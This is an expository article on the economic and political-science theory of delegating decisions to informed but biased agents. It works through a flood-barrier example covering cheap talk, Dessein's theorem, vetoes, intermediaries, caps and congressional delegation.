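# Delegating decisions to informed but biased agents

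## The choice between taking advice and handing over the decision

In economics and political science, delegation means letting someone else make a decision that one has the authority to make. People usually delegate because the other person knows more. A legislature lets an agency set safety standards, and a company's headquarters lets a local manager decide how much to invest. But the better-informed person often wants something slightly different. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a firm expanding into a new market. The local manager can see how much investment the market justifies, and headquarters cannot, but the manager may also like running a bigger business.

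Headquarters could keep the decision and ask for advice, but a manager who would overspend if left alone has the same reason to exaggerate when asked. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, describe a trade-off in which delegating means losing some control and keeping the decision usually means doing without some information.

### A minister, an official and a flood barrier

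Suppose a minister must set the height of a flood barrier. The right height depends on how the river will behave, which only an official who has studied the river knows. He wants the barrier somewhat higher than the minister would if she had his information, perhaps because the public would blame him for a flood but not for the cost of the barrier.

The minister is the *principal*, who has the authority to decide and may hand it over. The official is the *agent*, who knows more and either advises or decides. The *state* is the fact that determines the right decision, here the right height. The official's *bias*, written b, is the distance between the height he wants and the height the minister would want if she knew the state. Her *loss* is how much worse off a wrong height leaves her. The official's *discretion* is the set of heights he may choose without the minister overruling him.

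Bias in this sense is a difference in aims. The official knows exactly which barrier would suit the minister best, but he prefers a taller one. A forecaster who overestimates floods might correct himself when shown better data, but the official already has all the data and still wants the extra height. The minister knows how large b is but doesn't know the state. Both want a higher barrier when the river is more dangerous, and the gap between the heights they want is the same however dangerous it is.

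Management textbooks often recommend giving decisions to whoever has the information. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, point out that this advice assumes that the bias, b, is zero. In that case the minister should let the official decide. The theory is about what she should do when the official is biased.

### What guessing costs, and what the official costs

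Suppose the possible heights run from 0 to 1 and the minister thinks the right height, θ (theta), is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. Her loss is the squared error, so a barrier 0.2 away from the right height gives her a loss of 0.04, and one 0.4 away gives her a loss of 0.16. The official wants a height of θ + b, and the official's loss is the squared distance from that height. Neither pays the other. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, credit this set-up to the economist Bengt Holmström, and much of the later literature uses it because it keeps the calculations simple.

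If the minister decides alone, she has to pick one height a without knowing θ. Her expected loss is

$$\int_0^1 (a-\theta)^2\,d\theta = \left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{12}.$$

The first term is zero when she builds exactly 1/2, and her choice doesn't affect the second, which measures her ignorance. So her best choice alone is to build 1/2 every time, with an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

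If the official decides freely, he builds the barrier to height θ + b. It is then too high by b in every state, and the minister loses b². With a bias of 0.1 she loses 0.01, about an eighth of her expected loss from guessing. With a bias of 0.2 she loses 0.04, roughly half. The two losses are equal at a bias of about 0.289, so the minister does better by handing over the decision than by guessing even when the official wants the barrier higher by a quarter of the whole range.

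The official also dislikes it when the minister guesses. If she builds 1/2, his expected loss is 1/12 + b², which is more than hers. Because they share an interest in matching the barrier to the river, he has some reason to tell her something useful when she asks.

The break-even point depends on how much the minister knows about the likely heights. Researchers have studied a principal who doesn't know the odds and so judges each arrangement by its worst case. A barrier fixed at 1/2 can miss the right height by half the range, for a loss of 1/4, while the official always misses by b. By this standard, full delegation beats the fixed height for any bias below 1/2.

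### The minister's options

Guessing and letting go completely are the two extremes, and the minister has other choices.

She can ask the official and then decide. In the standard models his answer is *cheap talk*: he can say anything without penalty, she cannot check it, and it binds neither of them. She knows his bias, but she can't correct for it by subtracting b from his report, because he will anticipate the discount. If she takes his word, he reports θ + b. If she subtracts b, he reports θ + 2b, and if she subtracts 2b, he reports θ + 3b. No discount makes an exact figure believable. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that she can believe only a vaguer message, which places the right height within some range.

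The minister can hand the decision over fully and let the official build what he likes. The key difference from taking advice is *commitment*, her ability to bind herself not to take the decision back. Suppose the official announces a barrier of 0.7 and the minister knows his bias is 0.1. She can infer that the right height is 0.6, and she would like to step in and lower the barrier. If the official expects her to do that, he will not announce 0.7, and his "decision" has turned back into advice. Anesi and Seidmann describe delegation as equivalent to a game of advice in which the listener moves first and promises what she will do in response to each message.

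Real principals can seldom make an absolute promise not to intervene. Krishna and Morgan observe that senior managers keep the power to intervene and sometimes use it, and that strategy guides advise firms to establish routines or a culture of non-intervention as a partial substitute for a binding promise. A minister might rely on a statute, or on the embarrassment of overruling her own expert in public.

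The minister can also hand the decision over within limits, by naming the heights she will accept and letting the official choose among them. Some limit is worth having in the flood example, because whenever the right height is above 1 − b, an official with full freedom builds higher than 1, which is more than she would ever want. Forbidding heights above 1 never makes her worse off and sometimes saves her money. Holmström showed that she should set the limit even lower. A *cap* of this kind, with free choice below it, is common in practice. Kleiner (2022), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, lists spending caps for managers, price ceilings for regulated firms and maximum tariffs in trade agreements. Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, call this threshold delegation and link it to how far the principal can commit herself.

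A principal can also limit an agent without using a cap. Anesi and Seidmann treat a criminal trial as delegation, in which the judge is the principal and the jury is the agent that establishes the facts. Jurors who are unsure about a murder charge may be tempted to compromise on a lesser one, so the judge tells them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. This removes an option from the middle of the range but leaves both ends available. When there are several decisions to make, the principal can also limit their total. If the ministry is building two barriers and the official wants both too high by the same amount, the minister can fix their combined height and let the official divide it, because his bias gives him no reason to favour one river over the other. Kleiner shows that delegation under a rule like this still has some value even when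 the bias is so large that, if each barrier were treated separately, the minister would do best to leave the official no choice.

This scale includes both deciding alone and delegating fully. The minister decides alone when the permitted set contains only 1/2, the minister's own guess, and delegates fully when it contains every height.

Finally, she can let the official propose a height and keep a veto. If she rejects the proposal, she gets a fallback, such as the old barrier, and cannot choose another height herself. How useful the veto is depends on what the official cares about. Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, consider an agent whose preferences don't depend on the state, like an official who wants the tallest barrier he can get on any river. If the minister sets a cap, she learns nothing from his choice because he always builds up to it. Hu and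 Lei show that veto arrangements serve her best in this case. The official in the flood example does care about the river. For agents like him, Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

### Why she cannot simply pay for honesty, or check

The first obstacle to rewarding the official for telling the truth is that the minister may never find out whether he did. A barrier that never overflows, for example, might be the right height or a metre too high. Krishna and Morgan assume that outsiders cannot verify the state even afterwards, so no contract can depend on it.

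A contract can still depend on what the official says or on what gets built. Because he is tempted to exaggerate, the minister would have to pay him more for reporting a lower height. In the flood example, the cheapest contract that makes him report exactly the right height, θ, pays him 2b(1 − θ), in the same units as her loss. This payment ranges from nothing when the right height is 1 to 2b when it is 0, and averages b. If she hands him the decision instead, she loses only b², which is less than b for any bias below 1. With a bias of 0.1, she would pay an average of 0.1 for perfect honesty, which is ten times her loss from letting him overbuild and more than the 0.083 she would lose by ignoring him and guessing. Krishna and Morgan credit the comparison with plain delegation to Marco Ottaviani, and they prove more generally that buying complete honesty is never the best contract.

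The calculation assumes that the minister can pay the official but cannot fine him, and it does not show that payments are useless. For a principal who keeps the final say, the best contract in Krishna and Morgan's version of this set-up pays for exact information in at most the lowest quarter of states and pays nothing elsewhere. Foerster and Habermacher (2025), in *Authority, communication, and internal markets*, let the agent charge a fee or offer the principal a side payment, and find that some decisions then move from the principal to the agent because he can compensate her for giving them up. Ministers do not normally pay their officials for individual reports, however, and most of the literature leaves out payments between principal and agent. Without them, the principal's contracting problem is to choose which decisions to permit, as Alonso and Matouschek (2008) explain in *Optimal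 delegation*.

Ruling out checks is the more debatable assumption. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts cheap talk with models in which the informed party can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. If the official could hide his river survey but not forge it, the minister would take silence as a sign that the survey supports a low barrier. An official whose survey supports a high barrier would therefore show it to her. Silence would then suggest an even lower barrier, giving an official with a middling survey reason to show his too. The same reasoning applies to surveys supporting progressively lower barriers until nearly all are disclosed, which leaves the minister little need to delegate.

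Most real advice probably falls between cheap talk, which the agent can falsify freely, and evidence he cannot falsify. Kartik mentions random audits, the labour of making up the numbers and plain dislike of lying as possible deterrents to false reporting. With such deterrents, the official still exaggerates and the minister still allows for it, but the report reveals more than cheap talk would. In Kartik's main example, once the deterrents are strong enough, asking for advice can beat full delegation at every level of bias. So the case for delegating depends partly on how easily the agent can get away with a false report, which will differ a lot between a vague professional opinion and a set of measurements that somebody could repeat.

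### Where the question came from

In economics, the usual starting point is Holmström, who took up the problem in work dated 1977, circulated a discussion paper called *On The Theory of Delegation*, and published the model in 1984. Economists already had a large theory of how to motivate people with pay, but Holmström asked what a principal should do when she cannot use pay and can only decide which choices to allow the agent.

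The same question matters in political science because a legislature cannot offer an agency a bonus for each well-judged regulation, but it can write a statute that gives the agency more or less discretion. Political scientists studied how much discretion legislatures should give, and to whom. One standard answer, which became known as the *ally principle*, is that whoever delegates should choose the agent whose aims are closest to their own, and give closer agents more freedom. In 1999, David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran built a theory of the US Congress around choices of this kind. Sean Gailmard and John Patty later asked why an official would make the effort to become an expert at all.

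Research on advice began with Crawford and Sobel and for some time developed separately from research on delegation. Dessein compared the two directly and found that a principal does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice, as long as her aims and the agent's do not differ too much relative to her own uncertainty.

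## Formal models: why handing over a decision can beat taking advice

To compare delegation with advice, we need to calculate how much the minister loses when she asks the official and then decides for herself. The method comes from Crawford and Sobel. She cannot believe the official if he gives an exact height, so the first step is to work out how vague his advice must be for her to believe it.

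### What the official can credibly say

Suppose the official says only "low" or "high", and both sides take "low" to mean that the right height is below some cutoff x. The minister builds to the middle of whichever range he reports, which is x/2 for "low" and (1 + x)/2 for "high". The official knows this, so he picks the word that produces a height closer to the one he wants, θ + b.

The words keep their meaning only if he switches from "low" to "high" exactly when the right height passes x. At that point the height he wants, x + b, must lie halfway between the two barriers:

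$$x+b=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{x}{2}+\tfrac{1+x}{2}\right)\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=\tfrac12-2b.$$

With a bias of 0.1, the line falls at 0.3, and the two barriers are 0.15 and 0.65. If the river needs 0.29, the official wants 0.39, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully says "low". If it needs 0.31, he wants 0.41, which is closer to 0.65, so he truthfully says "high".

Splitting the range in the middle would not work. The barriers would then be 0.25 and 0.75, and an official whose river needs 0.45 would want 0.55 and say "high". To prevent this, the "high" category must be broad enough that its barrier is taller than even he wants unless the river is dangerous. As his bias grows, the line between the categories moves down, reaching zero at a bias of 0.25. Beyond that, he would say "high" about every river, and the minister would learn nothing by asking.

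A smaller bias leaves room for more categories. The same halfway condition applies at every dividing line, and it makes each category wider than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest category has width w and there are N of them, the widths must add up to the whole range:

$$Nw+2N(N-1)b=1.$$

Since w must be positive, N categories are possible only when 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. A bias of 0.05 allows up to three categories, with widths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven. In each case the official can be fairly precise about a tame river, where his report goes against his own interest, but must be much vaguer about a dangerous one.

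Crawford and Sobel proved that advice takes this form under much more general assumptions than those in the flood example. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and gave a counterexample to them, but they also supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

A worse outcome is always possible, in which the minister ignores everything the official says. He then has no reason to choose his words carefully, so she is right to ignore him. The calculations below assume the most informative advice that his bias allows, so they show advice at its best.

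### The loss from advice

Within a category of width w, the minister builds to the middle, and her average squared error is w²/12. The right height falls in that category with probability w, so the category adds w³/12 to her expected loss. The widths average 1/N and rise in steps of 4b, and adding up the N contributions gives

$$L_N=\frac{1}{12N^2}+\frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}.$$

The first term is what she would lose if the N categories were equally wide. The second is the extra loss from making them unequal, which is necessary because equal categories would not be credible. Adding a category makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total falls exactly when the official's bias is small enough for him to use the extra category credibly, so the finest credible advice is also the best advice.

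### Dessein's theorem

If the minister hands over the decision, she loses b². Dessein showed that in this setting she should do so whenever the official could have told her anything useful. This follows from the formula above. Useful advice needs at least two categories, and when N is 2 or more, (N² − 1)/3 is at least 1, so the second term of the loss from advice is at least b². The first term is positive, so the total loss from advice is greater than the loss from delegation.

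When the bias is 0.25 or more, asking gives her no information, so she again builds 1/2 and loses 1/12. She still loses less by delegating if the bias is below the break-even point of about 0.289.

| Bias (b) | Categories in the best advice | Loss with the best advice | Loss with delegation | Better for the minister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | Delegating |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | Delegating |
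| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | Delegating |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | Delegating |
| 0.27 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0729 | Delegating |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | Deciding alone |

So in this example, the minister should never ask for advice and then use it, whatever the official's bias. Either she should let him decide, or his bias is so large that asking him would not help.

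The official also prefers delegation, because he loses nothing when he makes the decision himself. If he only advises, the minister builds what is right for her on average, which is too low for him by b, and the vagueness of his message adds to his loss. With a bias of 0.1, he loses about 0.041 when he advises, and the minister loses 0.031.

### Why a small bias does so much damage

When the bias b is small, the best advice has roughly 1/√(2b) categories. Each of the two terms in the loss is then about b/6, so the total is about b/3. The loss from delegation is b². Halving the bias therefore halves the loss from advice but cuts the loss from delegation to a quarter, so the relative advantage of delegation grows as the two people's aims get closer.

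Even a nearly unbiased adviser can give imprecise advice, which is perhaps the least intuitive part of the result. An official with a bias of 0.01 would overbuild by only a hundredth of the range if he made the decision himself. As an adviser, he can divide the range into only seven parts, and the widest covers more than a quarter of it. The minister's error can then be as large as 0.13, thirteen times the bias.

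Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, split the principal's expected loss into two parts. The *loss of information* is the uncertainty that remains when the decision is made. The *loss of control* comes from making a decision other than the one the principal would want given what the message reveals. In the flood example, the minister loses only information if she takes advice and only control if she delegates fully. If she keeps control, the official knows she will build what suits her once she has heard him, so each category has to be wider than the last.

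Delegation and advice also produce different kinds of error. With a bias of 0.05, a delegated barrier is always 0.05 too high, while the error under advice ranges from zero to about 0.27. In an earlier version of his paper, Dessein lists the principal's risk aversion among the factors that affect the benefits of delegation. A minister who minds one disastrous barrier more than a long run of slightly expensive ones has an extra reason to delegate.

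Dessein's more general condition is that the conflict must not be too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the flood example, the minister's loss from guessing is the variance of the right height, and her loss from delegating is b², so delegating beats guessing when the bias is smaller than the standard deviation. Suppose she already knows from an old survey that the right height is between 0.4 and 0.6. The standard deviation drops from 0.289 to about 0.058. Previously, she should have delegated to an official with a bias of 0.1, but doing so now would give her a loss of 0.01, compared with 0.0033 from guessing. He couldn't advise her usefully either, because credible advice over such a narrow range requires a bias below 0.05. She should therefore decide without him, even though his bias is the same as before.

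### Keeping a veto

A minister who is nervous about full delegation might want to keep a veto. Dessein found that keeping one usually makes the principal worse off, and the flood example shows how that can happen.

Suppose an old barrier stands at 0.4, and the minister can either accept the official's proposal or keep the old barrier. The official's bias is 0.05. If he proposes 0.46, the height he would build if free to choose, she infers that the right height is 0.41 and keeps the old barrier because it is closer. She would reject any straightforward proposal between 0.4 and 0.5 for the same reason. The official expects this, so when he wants a height in that range, he either settles for the old barrier or proposes something taller than he wants so that she won't veto it.

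The minister spends less than he would like when he settles and more when he inflates. As long as the gap lies well inside the range, the two happen equally often, so he still overbuilds by b on average and the veto only adds noise. A gap of width g in the proposals she will accept adds g³/12 to her expected loss. A gap of 0.2 adds about 0.0007 to the 0.0025 she would lose under full delegation. She is still far better off than with advice, but slightly worse off than if she had given up the veto.

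With a bias as extreme as 0.4, however, letting the official decide freely would give her a loss of 0.16, about twice her loss from guessing. If the fallback is 1/2, a veto guarantees that her loss is no more than 0.083.

The finding depends on what the official might propose and on where the fallback comes from. In *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, Marino considers an agent who would carry out some low-quality projects if nobody could stop him. If the threat of a veto makes him drop those projects and they are common enough, keeping a veto beats delegating at any feasible degree of conflict.

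In *Veto-Based Delegation*, Mylovanov (2005) lets the principal choose the fallback in advance. Suppose the official's bias is 0.1 and the minister sets the fallback at 0.9. She will reject every proposal above 0.9, because the fallback suits her better, and accept every proposal below it, so the veto has the same effect as a cap. Mylovanov proved that a veto with a suitable fallback can achieve any outcome compatible with the agent's incentives. Relying on a veto is therefore much less risky for a minister who can choose the fallback than for one whose fallback is an existing barrier of an unsuitable height.

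### Handing the decision to someone in between

Dessein also found that the principal should sometimes give the decision to an intermediary, who limits the loss of control but is close enough to the agent for the two to communicate.

Suppose the official's bias is 0.3. The minister should not let him decide, and he can tell her nothing credible. She appoints a director whose own bias is 0.15, halfway between them. What limits the official's advice to the director is the difference between their aims, which is only 0.15, so he can credibly use two categories, with the dividing line at 0.2. The director then builds 0.15 more than the minister would have built with the same information. Her loss is

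$$0.15^2+\left(\tfrac{1}{48}+0.15^2\right)\approx 0.066,$$

where the first term is the director's overbuilding and the bracket is the vagueness of the advice he receives. Letting the official decide would cost her 0.090, and guessing would cost 0.083.

A director whose preferences lie halfway between the minister's and the official's helps in this way when the official's bias is between about 0.20 and 0.35. Below that range, using the director makes the minister worse off. With a bias of 0.05, the minister would lose about 0.009 by delegating to the director and 0.0025 by delegating directly to the official, because any intermediary has to rely on the official's advice, which loses some of the information.

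However, by Dessein's theorem, a director whose aims differ from the official's by 0.15 would do better to delegate the decision to the official. If he does, the official overbuilds by 0.3 and the minister again loses 0.090. She needs a director who will keep the decision, or some way to limit what he can delegate.

Liang's *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* studies what happens when a senior official can pass authority on. The minister cannot deal directly with the junior official who knows the state, so she gives the senior a range of permitted decisions, and he chooses how much of it to give the junior. If the senior's bias lies between hers and the junior's, she can do as well as if she had dealt with the junior herself. She sets the upper limit she would have set for the junior, and the senior passes on the whole range because he would have allowed the junior more. This fails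 when the senior is biased in the opposite direction, because he sets the upper limit too low. It also fails when he is more biased than the junior, because he forbids low decisions that the minister would have welcomed.

The minister sometimes does better to promote the more biased of two officials. If their biases are 0.1 and 0.2, Liang's formulas give her a loss of about 0.015 when the more biased official is the senior and about 0.029 when he is the junior. The junior uses the information, and the minister gains more from having the less biased official in that post than she loses from the senior's interference. She should make the more biased official the junior, under the other's supervision, only when he is much more biased than the other.

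Liang also finds cases in which Dessein's ranking reverses. Delegation can be worse for the minister than advice when she has to work through a senior whose bias is opposed to the junior's. When she takes advice, the senior deliberately makes the junior's reports less precise before passing them on, which gives the junior less reason to exaggerate. If she delegates instead, she can get only the arrangements that the senior is willing to put in place.

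### Decisions with only a few possible answers

So far the minister has been able to build to any height, and much of the difficulty with advice comes from that freedom. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, study decisions with only two possible answers. In one of their examples, a bank rewards loan officers for completed loans, but its underwriting department decides which applications to accept.

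In this model, a project is good or bad, and the agent has an imperfect signal of which. He gains more than the principal does from a good project, so he is willing to accept on weaker evidence. Suppose 40% of loan applications are good, a good loan earns the bank 1, and a bad one costs it 1. Without advice, the bank would reject them all. The loan officer recommends every application that meets his own standard, including some that the bank would turn down if it saw his evidence. But the bank hears only "accept", whether the application is marginal or excellent. If the recommended loans are profitable on average, the bank should follow the recommendation, and the outcome is the same as if it had let the officer decide.

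With one of the signal patterns that Garfagnini and colleagues use, the bank should follow the loan officer's recommendation as long as his private benefit from a good loan is less than five times the bank's profit on it. Above that level, the bank should ignore him, and letting him decide would be worse than rejecting every loan. So delegation never beats advice when the decision is yes or no and the principal has no information of her own. The bank cannot partly discount a recommendation to accept, so the officer has no reason to exaggerate it.

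A principal with more options could create the same effect by deliberately ruling some out. Kolotilin and colleagues examine a principal who can exclude some decisions in advance but cannot commit to how she will choose among the rest. Their main example is university tenure. A university could respond to a department's recommendation with a pay rise or a delay, but it commits to either promotion or dismissal and still makes the final decision itself.

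Suppose the ministry buys moulds for barriers of only two heights, 0.29 and 0.71, and the official's bias is 0.2. He recommends the lower barrier when the right height is below 0.3 and the higher one otherwise. If she hears that the right height is above 0.3, the minister would like to build 0.65, but she has no mould for it. She follows his advice because 0.71 is much closer to 0.65 than 0.29 is. With ordinary advice and the same bias, the dividing line would be at 0.1, and she would learn very little from most reports. Her loss is about 0.039 with the two moulds, compared with 0.061 under ordinary advice and 0.040 under full delegation.

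Both barriers are higher than the minister would choose after hearing the official. She has moved them towards his preferences, and in return he tells her more. Adding a third mould could make things worse. With heights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, she would still be willing to follow every recommendation, but the official would hardly ever recommend the lowest barrier, and her loss would rise to 0.043. With more options, she is more tempted to depart from his advice, and she can remove that temptation only by choosing poor heights for the barriers.

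For small biases, this kind of commitment captures nearly all the benefit of delegation. With a bias of 0.05, ordinary advice supports three categories, while a list chosen in advance can support up to ten. When the bias b is small, the loss from the best list is about 4b²/3, compared with b² for delegation and b/3 for advice. Above a bias of about 0.197, the list is better than full delegation. The choice also depends on attitudes to risk, because delegation produces the same error every time, while the list's errors vary. Kolotilin and colleagues show that a principal who is close to indifferent about risk should prefer the list at any bias below 0.5.

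In a 2012 version of the paper, Kolotilin and colleagues describe several situations in which a principal has only this power. A court may be able to verify what somebody decided but not what an adviser recommended. A factory owner who buys one type of assembly line can no longer make certain products, but she still chooses among those the line can make. Some organisations forbid managers to delegate decisions for which they are accountable, but let them rule options out. In settings like these, Dessein's choice between full delegation and unrestricted advice leaves out the arrangement most likely to be available to the principal.

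### A principal who knows something herself

The minister in the flood example knows nothing about her river beyond the range of possible heights. Most real principals know a little more. When Garfagnini and colleagues give the principal a private signal, taking advice becomes strictly better than delegating, at least for yes-or-no decisions.

Suppose a bank reads each application before deciding whether to leave it to the loan officer. It will reject the hopeless applications, accept the obviously good ones, and hand over only those in the middle. It could get the same result by asking him for a recommendation on every application and following it only for the middle ones. But asking also lets him say more than yes or no, such as how strong he thinks the application is, and the bank can combine his answer with what it already knows, which it can't do when it delegates.

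Requiring both sides to agree does worse than either arrangement. An officer with sole authority is careful because his "yes" is final. If the bank also has a vote, his "yes" counts only when the bank agrees, so he can be less cautious.

Uncertainty about the agent's aims also counts against delegation. Garfagnini and colleagues report that Marco Ottaviani found advice better than delegation in Crawford and Sobel's model when the principal does not know the agent's bias. They also cite work by Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty in which the agent observes only one part of the state, and either delegation or advice can be better, even when the bias is small. The flood example assumes that the minister knows b exactly and that the official knows θ exactly. Dessein's clear ranking of delegation and advice depends on something close to both assumptions.

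### An expert who chooses what to study

The official in the flood example already has his information. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, Deimen and Szalay (2019) study an expert who must first decide what to find out. They leave aside the effort of learning and focus on which subject the expert chooses to learn about.

The best decision for the principal and the best decision for the expert are both unknown, but they are positively correlated. Before any research, both sides prefer to keep the status quo, so they disagree only because of what the expert discovers. The expert can study either quantity as precisely as he likes, and the principal can see what he is studying but not what he finds.

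If the principal delegates, the expert learns exactly what is best for himself and does it. If she keeps the decision, learning this would serve him badly, because she would discount his advice. If she would discount it heavily enough, he does better to learn exactly what is best for her and stay partly ignorant about his own interests. His recommendation is then unbiased, so she can follow it in full.

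The gain can be large. Suppose the principal's and the expert's ideal decisions each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The principal loses 1 on average if she keeps the status quo, 0.4 if she delegates, and 0.2 if she receives unbiased advice. The expert also loses 0.2 with unbiased advice. He would prefer to make the decision himself, but he would rather give advice that she follows than know his own ideal decision and have her discount what he says.

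Deimen and Szalay find that this works when extreme disagreements are fairly likely, as they might be when a firm could expand heavily into a new market or leave it. The expert's research must also be visible, like that of an in-house consultant whose requests for files are easy to monitor. If he could study his own interests in secret, he would, and advice would perform badly. The model also differs from the flood example in that the official there prefers tall barriers from the start, and no choice of research would remove that preference. The model applies better to a relationship in which earlier agreements have dealt with the known conflicts.

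If headquarters chooses the research, it may not matter who makes the decision. Deimen and Szalay (2015), in *Information, Authority, and Smooth Communication in Organizations*, imagine a car maker whose American division does the market research for a new model while its European division decides on the design. Headquarters has the Americans focus more on European customers, to the point where the Americans' preferred design is also the best estimate of what the Europeans would want. The European division then follows the advice in full, and the firm builds the same car whichever division decides.

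### Authority that can be taken back

Dessein's theorem compares taking advice with a decision that the principal has really given up. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that inside an organisation she cannot give it up by contract. She can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. She can delegate only informally, by making a promise that she has her own reasons to keep. In *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation*, Gibbons, Baker and Murphy look back on this work as treating delegation within organisations as necessarily informal.

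The flood example can show when such a promise would hold. Suppose the minister faces a similar decision every year. Each time the official announces a height, she could save b² by lowering it before anyone builds the barrier. If she does, he stops trusting her, and from then on she gets only advice, with the loss L that the table gives for his bias. Let δ (delta) be the weight she puts on next year's losses relative to this year's, including the chance that she will still be in office. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if

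$$b^2\le\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(L-b^2),\qquad\text{or more simply}\qquad b^2\le\delta L.$$

She needs a δ of about 0.16 with a bias of 0.05, 0.32 with a bias of 0.1, 0.66 with 0.2, and 0.87 with 0.27. The required δ rises because a larger bias increases her gain from intervening relative to what she would lose by falling back on advice. At a bias of 0.27, delegation would still be better for her than deciding alone, but a minister who thinks she has an even chance of leaving office before the next barrier could not credibly offer to delegate.

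## Formal models: how much discretion to give, and to whom

A minister who can commit to a rule has options besides taking advice and delegating fully. She can forbid the heights at which the official's bias would harm her most and let him choose among the rest. Holmström worked out where to set the limit.

### Holmström's cap

Suppose the minister lets the official build to any height up to a cap, c. On a tame river he builds θ + b, as he would with a free hand. Once θ + b exceeds c, he builds exactly c, because that is the permitted height closest to the one he wants. Her expected loss is

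$$b^2(c-b)+\int_{c-b}^{1}(c-\theta)^2\,d\theta=b^2(c-b)+\frac{b^3+(1-c)^3}{3}.$$

Raising the cap slightly changes this loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. So the best cap is 1 − b, and it leaves her with a loss of

$$b^2-\tfrac{4}{3}b^3.$$

With a bias of 0.2, the cap is 0.8, and the official builds to the cap whenever the river needs a barrier higher than 0.6. If the river needs 0.7, he builds 0.8 instead of the 0.9 he prefers. If it needs 0.95, he still builds 0.8, which is 0.15 too low. Overall, the cap reduces the minister's loss from 0.040 to 0.029.

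The right cap is 0.8 because the minister would choose that height herself if she knew only that the official had built up to the cap. She could infer that the river needs something between 0.6 and 1, and the average of that range is 0.8. With a cap of 0.9, the barriers built to the cap would be too tall on average, and with a cap of 0.7 they would be too low.

| Bias (b) | Best cap | Share of rivers on which the official reaches the cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with full delegation |
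|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 10% | 0.0023 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 20% | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 40% | 0.0293 | 0.0400 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 60% | 0.0540 | 0.0900 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 80% | 0.0747 | 0.1600 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.0833 | 0.2500 |

The cap hardly matters when the official's preferences are close to the minister's, but it matters a lot when they are not. Without a cap, she should stop delegating once the bias reaches about 0.289, whereas with one she gains something from delegating at any bias below 1/2. At a bias of 0.3, her loss with the cap is 0.054, compared with 0.066 if she appoints a director halfway between her and the official. At a bias of 1/2, the cap has fallen to 1/2, the lowest height the official ever wants, so he builds to that height on every river, just as if she had fixed it herself.

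### When a cap is the right kind of limit

Instead of setting a cap, the minister could forbid heights in the middle or permit only a few separate heights. Anesi and Seidmann credit Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano with proving in 1991 that no arrangement without payments is better for her than the cap in the flood example. More generally, Alonso and Matouschek found that a single unbroken range of permitted decisions is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

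How close they must be depends on which states are common. Bagwell and Amador (2019), in *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority*, show that a plain cap is best for a small upward bias as long as high states are at least as likely as low ones. Suppose the minister forbids some heights in the middle of the permitted range. An official who wants one of those heights chooses the nearest permitted height instead. If dangerous rivers are at least as common as tame ones, he moves up at least as often as down, so the gap does nothing to offset his overbuilding. If the probability falls steeply as the needed height rises, he moves down more often than up, and the gap may help.

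A gap can also help with an agent who responds too little to the state. A cautious official's preferred height might rise only from 0.4 on the tamest river to 0.6 on the most dangerous one. If he chooses freely, the minister loses about 0.053. If she permits only 0.25 and 0.75, he picks the lower height for the safer rivers and the higher one for the more dangerous rivers, and her loss falls to about 0.021. Alonso and Matouschek's analysis covers this kind of disagreement, in which the size and even the direction of the bias change with the state.

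Tariff law contains limits similar to Holmström's. The US Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 let the President negotiate cuts of up to 50% in each tariff, and a 1955 extension allowed cuts of up to 15% for most goods. Bagwell and Amador treat Congress as the principal and the President as an agent who prefers lower tariffs, because a national electorate includes consumers and exporters as well as the firms that compete with imports. During the talks, the President learns how much a foreign country's concessions are worth. In their model, Congress does best by setting a minimum tariff, rather than a cap like Holmström's, and letting the President choose freely above it.

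### Epstein and O'Halloran's delegation game

Political scientists derived a similar limit on discretion by studying how Congress delegates to agencies. An agency can issue a rule that Congress did not intend. Reversing it takes a new law, on which the House, the Senate and the President must normally agree, so the rule stands as long as one of them prefers it. Political scientists call this *bureaucratic drift*. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, argue that legislators anticipate drift and give an agency discretion only up to the point where the drawbacks of a little more would equal the benefits. Alternatively, the legislature can write the details itself through its committees, which trade favours and don't share everything they know.

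The formal version, from their book *Delegating Powers*, also published in 1999, has three steps. First, the legislature writes a law that sets a policy and lets the agency move it by at most d in either direction. The agency then learns the state, ω (omega). The legislature knows only that ω is equally likely to be anywhere between −R and R, so R measures its uncertainty. Finally, the agency chooses a policy within its limits, and the outcome is that policy plus ω. The legislature wants an outcome of 0, while the agency wants a positive outcome, X, which measures its bias.

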